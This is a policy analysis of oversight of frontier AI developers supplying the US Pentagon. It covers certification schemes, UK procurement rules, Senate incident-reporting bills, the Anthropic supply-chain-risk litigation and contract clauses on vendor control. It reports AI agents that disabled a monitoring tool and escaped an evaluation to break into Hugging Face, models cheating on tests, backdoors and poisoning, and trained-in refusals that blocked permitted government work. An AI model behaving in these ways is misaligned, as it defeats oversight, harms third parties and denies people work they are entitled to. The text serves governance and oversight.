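They favour a government-led scheme if policymakers think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. If the danger seems more moderate, industry certification or cooperation may be enough. The legal option would cost developers the most. Its example penalties range from $100,000 for poor paperwork to $10 million, plus millions more a day, for critical failures. It could also slow innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

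Current American policy is closest to voluntary cooperation. The security partnerships in NSPM-11 and the NSA's announcement this December both depend on companies choosing to take part. RAND rates this as the weakest option for both security and compliance, though it puts very little burden on industry.

Approval for federal use is the most natural option for a buyer, because the government could create it through purchasing rules without a new act of Congress. The developer would submit a security plan, pass an outside assessment and renew its approval after perhaps two years. It would also be reassessed after major changes to the model.

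But the example design has three flaws. First, it sets the security level by the sensitivity of the agency's data, so a model for personnel records could need much weaker protection than one for secret intelligence, even if both use the same weights. The level should also depend on what the model can do.

The design also requires the equivalent of SL5 for secret and top-secret data, a level that RAND described in 2024 as not yet possible. If the government applied the rule literally, the port analyst might not be able to use any frontier model. A more realistic rule would start at a level that developers can reach and raise it on fixed dates.

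The design also lets the developer choose its own assessor, so the developer could again pick a lenient one. A public body should choose the assessor instead. The Pentagon could then write the auditor's right of entry into its contracts, and the NSA could supply the attack team. The agency buying the model would read the verdict but could not edit it.

A contract works only on companies that want the government's business. A developer with a dangerous model and no interest in federal sales could decline to sign one, so the government would need a law to reach it.

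### Britain's rules for suppliers

Britain gives much of the checking to the officials who buy or build the AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires them to have the same confidence in AI from a supplier as in AI the ministry makes itself. The rules cover everything from office software to weapons.

A supplier has to show that it has suitable people, processes and experience for the intended use. If it builds on someone else's software, it must explain why that doesn't undermine confidence in the result. Someone also has to document where all the training and test data came from, so that the ministry can tell whether the data is lawful, fit for purpose and free of tampering.

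These demands go further into a model's origins than most American rules do. The ministry also requires its staff to analyse security threats, but it only recommends that they include the development environment and the supply chain. The rulebook uses "should" for that part, which means recommended practice rather than a duty.

These rules are hard to apply to frontier models, because a developer that trained on billions of web pages can't easily document the origin of each one and may not want to reveal its sources. The ministry allows for this by describing many of its requirements as "the aiming point or ideal end state". It says teams that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how to meet the requirements, so in practice they can still buy a model with incomplete records.

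UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major defence organisation now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. That officer or a delegate must be satisfied that any AI from abroad meets British policy. This requirement gives a named person a reason to ask an American developer hard questions, but no power to enter its offices.

Much of the evidence still comes from suppliers' documents. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a 2026 handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre with templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and risks. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a more detailed template that covers security and the supply chain. Good templates make it harder for suppliers to skip awkward questions, but someone still has to check the suppliers' answers.

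JSP 936 warns that the buying team may have to set up extra assurance of its own when a supplier's evidence falls short. Few teams could do this for a frontier developer, and hiring help may be difficult. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) describes both supply of and demand for AI assurance services as limited. A British team buying an American model would probably learn more from a shared American audit than from sending the developer another questionnaire.

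## What would Congress require AI contractors to report?

A bipartisan Senate bill would require the Pentagon's biggest AI contractors to tell it who has access to their model weights, which break-ins they have suffered and how their models have misbehaved. A company would have three days to report a theft of weights, but the deadline for reporting a model's misbehaviour would run from the day the company concluded that the problem was serious. The reporting requirements also wouldn't include inspections to find what the company had missed or left out.

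### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. According to Vincent, the bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days after it became law to write regulations on what contractors must report. The bill also provides for security guidance that contractors would not have to follow.

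The reporting duties would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions. It makes sense to start with large suppliers, which can afford the paperwork, but the value of a deal can be hard to determine. The four contracts of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million each, and a developer could hold one and have received only $20 million. That developer would meet the threshold if the rules counted the ceiling, but not if they counted payments. As with section 1513, the rules might not cover a developer that supplies the Pentagon only through another company.

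| What a covered contractor would report | When |
|---|---|
| Its security policies, practices and safeguards | Certified as accurate and complete at least every 90 days |
| Who has access to the model weights and to training | The same |
| Past cases of models evading safeguards, acting unprompted or otherwise behaving in "concerning" ways | The same |
| National security incidents, such as theft of weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
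| Material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model | Within seven days of discovering that the issue is material |

The most useful item may be the number of people who can reach the weights. If that number doubled between spring and summer, officials could ask why. Companies would also have to count who has access, and some would probably find accounts they had forgotten about.

Certification every 90 days is far more frequent than the yearly affirmation under CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for contractors, but it could still miss people. If the company updated its list only when it certified, an employee who got access to the weights a week after one certification and lost it a week before the next would never appear on the list.

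### Which event starts the clock

Suppose a developer's security team discovers at 09:00 on 1 March that someone copied a model's weights the previous November. The company must tell the Pentagon by 09:00 on 4 March, because the 72-hour deadline runs from the discovery rather than the theft.

On the same morning, an engineer at the company sees a model switch off a monitoring tool during a test. Several people discuss it, and on 10 March a manager concludes that it is material, meaning important enough that the Pentagon should know. The seven days start then, so the report is due by 17 March, sixteen days after the engineer saw the behaviour. The report would have been due by 8 March if the manager had reached that conclusion on 1 March, or by 7 April if the manager had taken until 31 March. If the manager had decided that the behaviour wasn't material, the company wouldn't have had to report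 it.

So the second reporting deadline runs from the company's own judgement. This can cause trouble even if the manager is honest, because someone who has seen models do strange things in tests every week for two years will probably be slower to worry than a military commander.

Gillibrand introduced a broader bill in June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its seven days start when the contractor discovers a behaviour that the Pentagon's guidance lists, or one that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". This is better because the manager's opinion no longer decides the date. If a reasonable person would have seen on 1 March that a model disabling its monitor was serious, the report would be due on 8 March.

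The difference could have mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert about the agents and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Under the October wording, the seven-day reporting period probably wouldn't have started that day. It might have started only on 19 July, when OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and the report would have been due on 26 July. OpenAI had told the public by 21 July, so the Pentagon might have gained nothing from the report.

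Under a reasonable-person test, the Pentagon could have argued that the reporting period began with the June alert. The report would then have been due on 4 July, six days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have replied that one alert during a test didn't indicate "a significant risk to national security", which is part of the June bill's definition. But the dispute would have been about what the staff saw, which is easier to establish than what they thought of it.

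The June bill is also clearer about unreleased models. Its reporting duty applies to incidents involving any model the contractor has developed or trained, so it would have covered the internal prototype in the Hugging Face attack even though the Pentagon never bought it. The bill treats a model's attempt to get into systems that hold its weights like an attempted theft by a person, and the company has 72 hours to report it.

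But the June bill sets different deadlines for incidents that can overlap. A company has 72 hours to report poisoned training data and seven days to report a backdoor. An engineer who finds that a model produces nonsense after a certain phrase may have found both, and may not know for weeks whether anyone planted the flaw. The company would be tempted to call it a backdoor and take the extra four days. The Pentagon's guidance could remove that temptation by applying the 72-hour deadline whenever a company can't rule out sabotage.

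### Who would check the reports?

The October bill would mainly require disclosure. Officials would get much more detail than the public does, but they would still rely on the developer's own account.

It's unclear whether the bill sets a penalty of its own. The June bill doesn't, relying instead on a clause in each contract. The Pentagon could therefore treat a missing report much like any other breach, for instance by withholding payment or ending the contract. These remedies are poorly suited to a company whose model hundreds of thousands of people use every day.

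The 90-day certification would help, at least against deliberate lies, because the government could cite the signed statement in a False Claims Act suit. Managers tend to ask more questions before they sign something that could end up in court.

Under the June bill, reports go first to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Emil Michael, who holds that post and is also chief technology officer, is one of the main people trying to get AI into use quickly, so he would have a reason to hope that a bad report wasn't serious. But the Secretary must also pass every report to at least six other recipients, including the contracting officer, Cyber Command and the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, and must notify the armed services committees within seven days of the Pentagon receiving it.

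Sending the reports to the NSA would allow limited verification. If its analysts learned from spying abroad that a foreign laboratory had a copy of an American model, they could use that evidence, which the developer doesn't control, to check whether the developer had reported a theft. But this would work only for thefts the NSA happened to hear about, and it wouldn't reveal much about careless access rules that nobody had yet exploited.

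Either bill would do more with a short addition giving the Pentagon the right to send an outside auditor, at short notice, to compare the company's list of people with access against the permissions on its servers. For one cluster, this might take a day or two. It would be far less work than a full audit, and it would give the company a good reason to keep the list accurate.

### Proposals that ask for less

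In June, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an amendment to the House's defence bill that covers much of the same ground but doesn't require contractors to do anything. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Secretary publish voluntary guidance on insider threats within 180 days, covering vetting, access controls, monitoring and the detection of unusual activity. The Secretary would finish an assessment of the risks within a year and update the guidance to match, so the first version would come out before the assessment was complete. A report to Congress would be due by 1 July 2028.

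Jackson's amendment has no minimum contract size, so it covers small developers that the October bill would miss. Leaving out a minimum is easier when the advice is optional. The amendment also has the Pentagon identify which jobs, models and systems need the most protection, and a buyer could later copy that list into a contract. But the Pentagon wouldn't learn from the amendment alone whether a company had followed the advice.

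The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act would give a similar task to the NSA. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* names its Senate sponsors as Republican Todd Young and Democrat Mark Kelly, both members of the Intelligence Committee. The NSA would write a security playbook that includes ways to protect model weights, according to FedScoop. The playbook would also identify the parts of the AI supply chain whose theft would most help a rival build its own models. MeriTalk adds that it would cover staff vetting and counterintelligence, and that the NSA would report to Congress within six months and again within a year, with an unclassified version for industry.

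The NSA knows more than the Pentagon's buyers do about how spies recruit people and break into networks, so its playbook would probably be better than guidance from the Secretary's office. But last year's defence act already requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign theft and sabotage, so a second law may add little.

Another House proposal would set up a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It is section 1501 of a House Armed Services Committee draft for this year's defence bill. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* explains that one official would track incidents, analyse them and ensure that someone fixed them. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected disclosures. The programme would emphasise learning, with little punishment for people who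 report in good faith, although Wiley is doubtful about how much the wording would protect them.

This programme could catch things that a company's official report leaves out. For example, an engineer at a subcontractor that prepared training data might disclose that a colleague had added strange examples. Aviation similarly lets pilots report their own mistakes in confidence, because people hide errors when they fear the consequences of reporting them. It's unclear who would be required to report and who would only be allowed to, so the programme doesn't yet replace a duty on the developer to report.

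Banks has also worked on the problem that developers may share too little with one another. In July he and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (2026) describes it as a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which can discourage competitors from coordinating. Developers could warn each other about break-ins, distillation campaigns and models that get out of control, so a company might be ready for an attack already tried on another. The bill permits this sharing but doesn't require it, and the Pentagon wouldn't necessarily receive the information.

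| Proposal | Who it covers | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and Gillibrand, October | Contractors with $100 million or more in Pentagon AI deals, with other conditions | Report on security, access, incidents and behaviour, and certify every 90 days |
| Gillibrand, June | Suppliers of models that the Secretary designates as frontier models | Report incidents and behaviour |
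| Jackson amendment | Pentagon AI contractors of any size with access to AI systems or related technical information | Nothing |
| NSA playbook | AI developers generally | Nothing |
| Defence incident programme | Unclear | Possibly report incidents |
| Banks and Schiff, July | AI developers generally | Nothing |

Gillibrand's June bill goes well beyond reporting. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets, restrict autonomous weapons and limit AI analysis of people in the United States. A senior official would have to approve each high-consequence use, such as support for lethal targeting, after realistic testing. None of those approval conditions concerns the developer's security. The October bill appears to keep the June bill's reporting provisions, add regular disclosures and drop the most contentious limits on the military. That may be why Gillibrand found a Republican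 partner for it.

The FRONTIER Act is a separate, broader AI bill. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containment after the Hugging Face attack. Containment rules would aim to keep AI agents inside their test environments, which is better than learning about an escape within seven days. But someone would still need to hear about escapes to know whether the rules were working.

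### The defence act of December 2026

In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes a bipartisan measure in the defence authorization act that would make AI companies with government contracts report potential insider threats. He seems to have tried to get the measure into the act before October. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year since the early 1960s, so adding a small defence bill to it is the surest way to get the bill enacted.

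The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the act for fiscal year 2027 by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on both versions.

On 8 December the text was still a proposal, which both chambers had to pass in the same form and the president had to sign. The House's copy, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), didn't yet have a bill number. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that each chamber released a version.

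One provision that does address AI security, section 234, sets up a pilot programme for software that automatically checks how well AI systems protect their data. Such software might show that everyone in an office can open a folder of training data. It could be useful, but the pilot does not require contractors to report a theft.

It isn't clear whether the negotiators kept any of the reporting proposals. Jackson wrote his amendment for Title VIII, and the House draft put the incident programme in Title XV, which covers cyberspace. The text also has an intelligence division, where a task for the NSA would fit. Banks and Gillibrand proposed their separate bill while the defence act was still under negotiation. They may have doubted that the reporting duty would survive, or wanted stronger wording ready for the negotiators.

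Even if the final act includes only guidance, the Pentagon could write reporting duties into its contracts or into the security rules that section 1513 of last year's act requires. It could do this without waiting for the October bill.

### Objections from industry

Public objections to this bill are hard to find. Developers and their trade groups have been more vocal about measures that help them. Google's John Connell, for instance, welcomed the antitrust exemption because it gives companies "clear rules of the road to share threat intelligence". The exemption lets a company decide what to share and with whom, so a company that supports it could still dislike having to report to its customer.

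Developers could reasonably complain that "concerning" behaviour is vague. A company that runs 100,000 test tasks a week and sees its model cheat in 1% of them has 1,000 cases. If it reported them all, officials would soon stop reading the reports. This is a good argument for requiring reports only of material cases, but not for letting the company decide which cases are material. Gillibrand's June bill would have the Pentagon publish examples of what to report, after consulting the NSA's AI security centre, which would make the duty more predictable.

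The short deadline should be manageable. Defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect protected information. The June bill would require only what the company knows at the time, with updates later, so a first report could be a page long.

A more serious objection is that the reports would give spies a second place to look for a developer's weak points. The June bill requires the Secretary to protect trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it also sends each report to many offices. The Pentagon could keep the names and technical details in one secure place and give the other offices a summary.

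A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also rewards the company for not looking for incidents. Suppose one developer monitors its agents closely and finds six serious problems a year, while a competitor barely monitors its agents and finds one. The first developer looks worse because it reports more problems. Officials should therefore read the incident reports alongside what each company says about its monitoring, and should worry about a large developer that never reports anything.

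The administration's general attitude towards regulation is a political obstacle. On the day Gillibrand introduced her June bill, President Trump signed an order that credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", as Defense One (2026) reported. Gillibrand argues that the Pentagon is moving towards using very powerful technology "without commonsense guardrails". Banks argues that reporting would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". These are reasons officials need the information, but they don't address how much it would cost to produce.

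### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

According to Fox, Banks is specifically concerned about Chinese nationals who work in American AI laboratories. Chinese intelligence services try to recruit people with access to valuable technology, and they can pressure those people's relatives in China. A developer that ignored this would be negligent. But a duty to report "potential" insider threats could become a duty to report people because of where they were born.

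Nationality is a poor way to find a spy. Suppose 1,000 people across the industry have access to model weights, including 150 Chinese nationals, and two of the 1,000 are spies. Even if both spies were Chinese nationals, reporting all 150 would flag 148 people who were not spies. Reporting by nationality would also miss people of other nationalities whom a foreign service had bribed or blackmailed. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, partly because of a perception that it treated people with ties to China more harshly.

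The damage could reach beyond the people a company reported. A researcher who expected to appear in a Pentagon file might move to a company without defence contracts, or leave the country. Managers might also keep Chinese colleagues away from the weights just to shorten the next report.

As Vincent describes them, the October bill's duties cover access, incidents and models, and don't single out any nationality. But the Pentagon would write the detailed regulations, and it could ask for the citizenship of everyone on the access list. Banks's argument about visibility doesn't settle what officials would do with that information.

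The June bill's wording is safer because it defines an insider incident by what someone does. A company would have to report an attempt by a foreign adversary, or by someone acting for one, to get at sensitive information or systems, including through "compromised personnel" or "covert affiliations". That would cover an employee who hides payments from a foreign laboratory, but not one who was born in Shanghai and has done nothing wrong. The regulations could add that nationality alone is never grounds for a report, and that anyone reported by mistake can have the record corrected.

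## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about trusting a vendor?

The dispute showed that the Pentagon can stop trusting a vendor without finding any fault in its security. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could make that designation, and neither ruling depended on how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

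### The contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. They banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding.

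In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept the phrase "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Treating Claude as a danger is hard to reconcile with treating it as indispensable.

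Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letters arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

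### Each side's reasons

The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights within the law. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. A commander can't easily plan an operation that relies on a tool whose maker might object halfway through. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer told judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the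 government and turn down its business, but argues that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations.

Anthropic argued that it understood Claude's failures better than the Pentagon did, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone. It also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law gave Americans too little protection. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and before the designation he told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the one Michael mentioned. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon can choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The company complained that Hegseth had used a law against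 sabotage to punish it for its public statements and its bargaining position. It also pointed out that it couldn't switch Claude off once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems.

### What a supply-chain-risk designation is

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a company from certain contracts, and from subcontracts under them, because someone might tamper with its products. Congress created the Pentagon's version in 2010 because it worried that the global technology industry gave attackers ways to slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes Anthropic's designation as the first applied to an American company.

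Hegseth used two laws with similar purposes but different wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010, for the Pentagon | 2018, for federal agencies |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
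| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless national security is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Before excluding a company under either law, the Secretary must find in writing that national security requires the exclusion because it would lower the risk of tampering, and that no milder measure would reasonably be enough. For section 3252, the Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and the Secretary must tell Congress which milder measures he considered.

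### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California over section 3252 and the orders of 27 February, and in Washington over section 4713. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures challenged in California while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to do the same for section 4713. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

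Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had openly argued about contract terms. The government had no reason to expect that a stubborn negotiator would become a saboteur. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, had assessed the risk instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't discuss milder measures. Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar contractors from all business with the company. Anthropic lost on its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

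In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The argument about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the department acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards.

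Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement. A company that trains its own limits into a model might "manipulate" how the product works without being an adversary who subverts it. But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas thought the exchange over the military operation raised real doubt, whereas Lin noted that it consisted of one executive's question to a software vendor, and that nobody at Anthropic tried to stop anything. The best-documented refusal in Lin's record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude.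 This refusal is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that trained-in limits can block legitimate government work.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's words pointed to a narrower kind of threat. The technology trade group CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

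On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can use section 4713 to keep Claude out of its contracts. Lin's ruling went against most of the agencies that had carried out Trump's wider ban, but it doesn't oblige any agency to buy from Anthropic.

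### Did anyone find a security problem?

Nothing in the public record indicates that the Pentagon found a weakness in how Anthropic protects its weights, vets its staff or guards its training data. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had cloud approvals up to Impact Level 5. These are only modest evidence of good security, because the checks cover little of how a developer trains its models.

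The government's entire written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation, but he didn't explain how. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and the government didn't rebut it. The government then told Lin that its true concern was that Anthropic would poison a future version, not that it had live access. It conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

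Poisoning is a reasonable fear. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they install it, and Lin gave this testing a lot of weight, but such tests can easily miss a deliberately hidden trigger. The same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, though, so the risk is a reason to inspect every developer's training rather than exclude one of them. The government's position on contractors also fits badly with the fear. A poisoned model could hide a flaw in software it writes, yet the government's lawyers said that the section 3252 designation wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

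Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, doubt about whether Claude would do what the military asked was enough to justify the designation, so the Pentagon didn't need a finding about security practices. Designations therefore give developers little reason to protect their weights better, since a company with excellent security could still receive one and a careless company might avoid attention by accepting every contract term.

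### The vendor clauses in NSPM-11

Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, addresses some of the same worries through contract terms. One clause requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without federal approval. Another lets agencies end contracts over a pattern of conduct that violates policy.

An agency can check much of the clause on vendor control for itself. To test whether a developer could disable the port analyst's model, engineers could cut every connection to the company, cancel its staff's accounts and set the system's clock a year ahead. If the model stops, it probably depends on a licence check or an outside server. They should run this test on a copy so that a hidden off switch doesn't interrupt an operation.

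Material changes are easy to detect when the agency or its host has the files. Engineers can compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number does, and compare it with the approved version's hash. They need to do the same for the instructions, filters and other software around the model, because a developer can greatly change a model's answers without changing its weights.

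This is harder in a cloud that the developer runs, where the agency never sees the files. Some chips can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, which would help if the agency trusts the chip maker and the statement covers the weights. Otherwise the agency has to look for changes in the model's answers.

**Degradation** is the hardest to prove that way. Suppose a model gets 95% of 1,000 test questions right in March, and the agency gives it 1,000 similar questions in June. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

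√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point

The agency could be reasonably confident that the model had become worse only if the score fell by about 2 points, since a 1-point fall could easily be chance. Using the same questions both times would let the agency detect smaller declines, but a developer that recognised the questions could answer them properly and give worse answers to others.

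None of these checks would catch a backdoor that was in the approved version from the start, because the fingerprint would still match. Under the clause, a developer that finds a dangerous flaw also has to wait for federal approval before fixing it, so agencies need a fast way to approve urgent repairs.

Claude Gov already seems to have met much of this requirement on the Pentagon's systems, where Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down an installed model. The clause wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was about what the contract allowed the Pentagon to do with a working model.

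The termination clause is closer to what happened, but one refusal to sign a new term is hardly a repeated pattern. Agencies could make the clause fairer by recording specific conduct, such as unapproved updates or refusals of tasks that the contract allows, and giving the company a chance to correct it. If they counted public criticism as conduct against policy, they would probably be back in court before a judge like Lin. Ending a contract is still much milder than a designation, since it doesn't mark the company as a possible saboteur or force other contractors to drop it.

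### Open-weight models

An open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, makes the rule against disabling a system much easier to satisfy. The agency keeps its own copy, so a developer that later objects to how the Pentagon uses the model can refuse to help but can't withdraw it. Engineers can check the fingerprint whenever they like, and they can retrain the model if it refuses lawful military tasks.

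Unapproved changes can be harder to trace in an open model, however, because several companies may retrain, compress or repackage it before an agency receives it, and any of them could add a backdoor. The agency has to establish where its copy came from and who altered it. The original developer may have no contract with the government and no duty to answer questions. Adversaries also have the same weights without needing to steal them. And the agency still can't see how the developer trained the model, or count on getting a better one next year.

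### Three kinds of trust

The Pentagon used "trust" to mean several different things in this dispute. An agency would do better to distinguish them, because each needs different evidence.

| What the agency trusts | Useful evidence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor is secure | An audit of its weights, staff access and training | A spy steals the model or tampers with it |
| The vendor will keep supplying | Contract terms, a copy the agency controls, a tested replacement | The vendor withdraws, fails or loses interest |
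| The vendor agrees with the agency's policies | Negotiations, and tests of which tasks the model refuses | The vendor rejects a use that the agency wants |

A security audit can establish only whether a vendor is secure. If auditors had confirmed that no Anthropic employee acting alone could copy Claude's weights, the company would still have refused to sign Hegseth's contract. If they had found that a shared password opened the weight storage, Anthropic could have fixed the problem that afternoon, and the argument about autonomous weapons would have continued. Auditors also can't guarantee that a company will want the Pentagon's business in two years.

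The Pentagon's best argument for joining these questions is that Anthropic trains its principles into Claude, so a disagreement about policy could make the model unreliable even on tasks the contract permits. Lawfare thought the designation had serious legal problems but accepted that Claude gave reason for concern about the vendor's reliability. However, an agency could measure this directly by giving the model 1,000 lawful tasks of the kind its staff do and counting the refusals. If Claude refused 30 and a competitor refused two, the agency would have a good reason to choose the competitor without having to accuse Anthropic of sabotage.

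Agreement on policy can also lead an agency to trust a vendor too much. Some companies accepted "lawful operational use" in May, as the Pentagon wanted, but that doesn't show who can copy their model weights.

### What can a developer check about the government?

A developer can check very little about how the military uses its model. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms it had no technical means of enforcing. If an office had used Claude to search Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or the news. A developer that agrees to "all lawful uses" has to trust the government even further, because officials decide what the law allows and may keep their reasoning secret.

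The Pentagon has good reasons not to show a company its prompts. The prompts could reveal a target or a source, and a foreign spy at the developer might read them. But the Pentagon's inspector general, who is supposed to investigate the department independently, could check them on the developer's behalf. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't read. The inspector general could examine the high-scoring prompts and tell the company only whether the department had kept to the contract.

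Inspection would work better for surveillance than for weapons. An inspector could notice thousands of requests about people in Ohio, though a prompt doesn't always show whether someone is American. To tell whether a person approved a strike, the inspector would also need records from the software and the chain of command around the model. In both cases, an office that wanted to hide something could run the model on a system it hadn't mentioned. Auditors at a developer face the same problem.

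## Would checks on developers speed adoption or slow it?

A check on a developer would probably delay the first agency to use its model but save time for later agencies, if those agencies accept the result. There is little evidence, though, that agencies are holding back because nobody has inspected the developers. Officials mostly cite rules, money and staff as the things that slow them down.

The argument that checks speed adoption has four premises:

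1. Agencies hold back from frontier AI because they can't judge its risks.
2. Credible checks would let them judge those risks.
3. One check can serve many agencies.
4. Adoption therefore spreads further and lasts longer.

Brundage and colleagues write that the lack of outside scrutiny "inhibits confident deployment of AI in high-stakes contexts", and they want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence.

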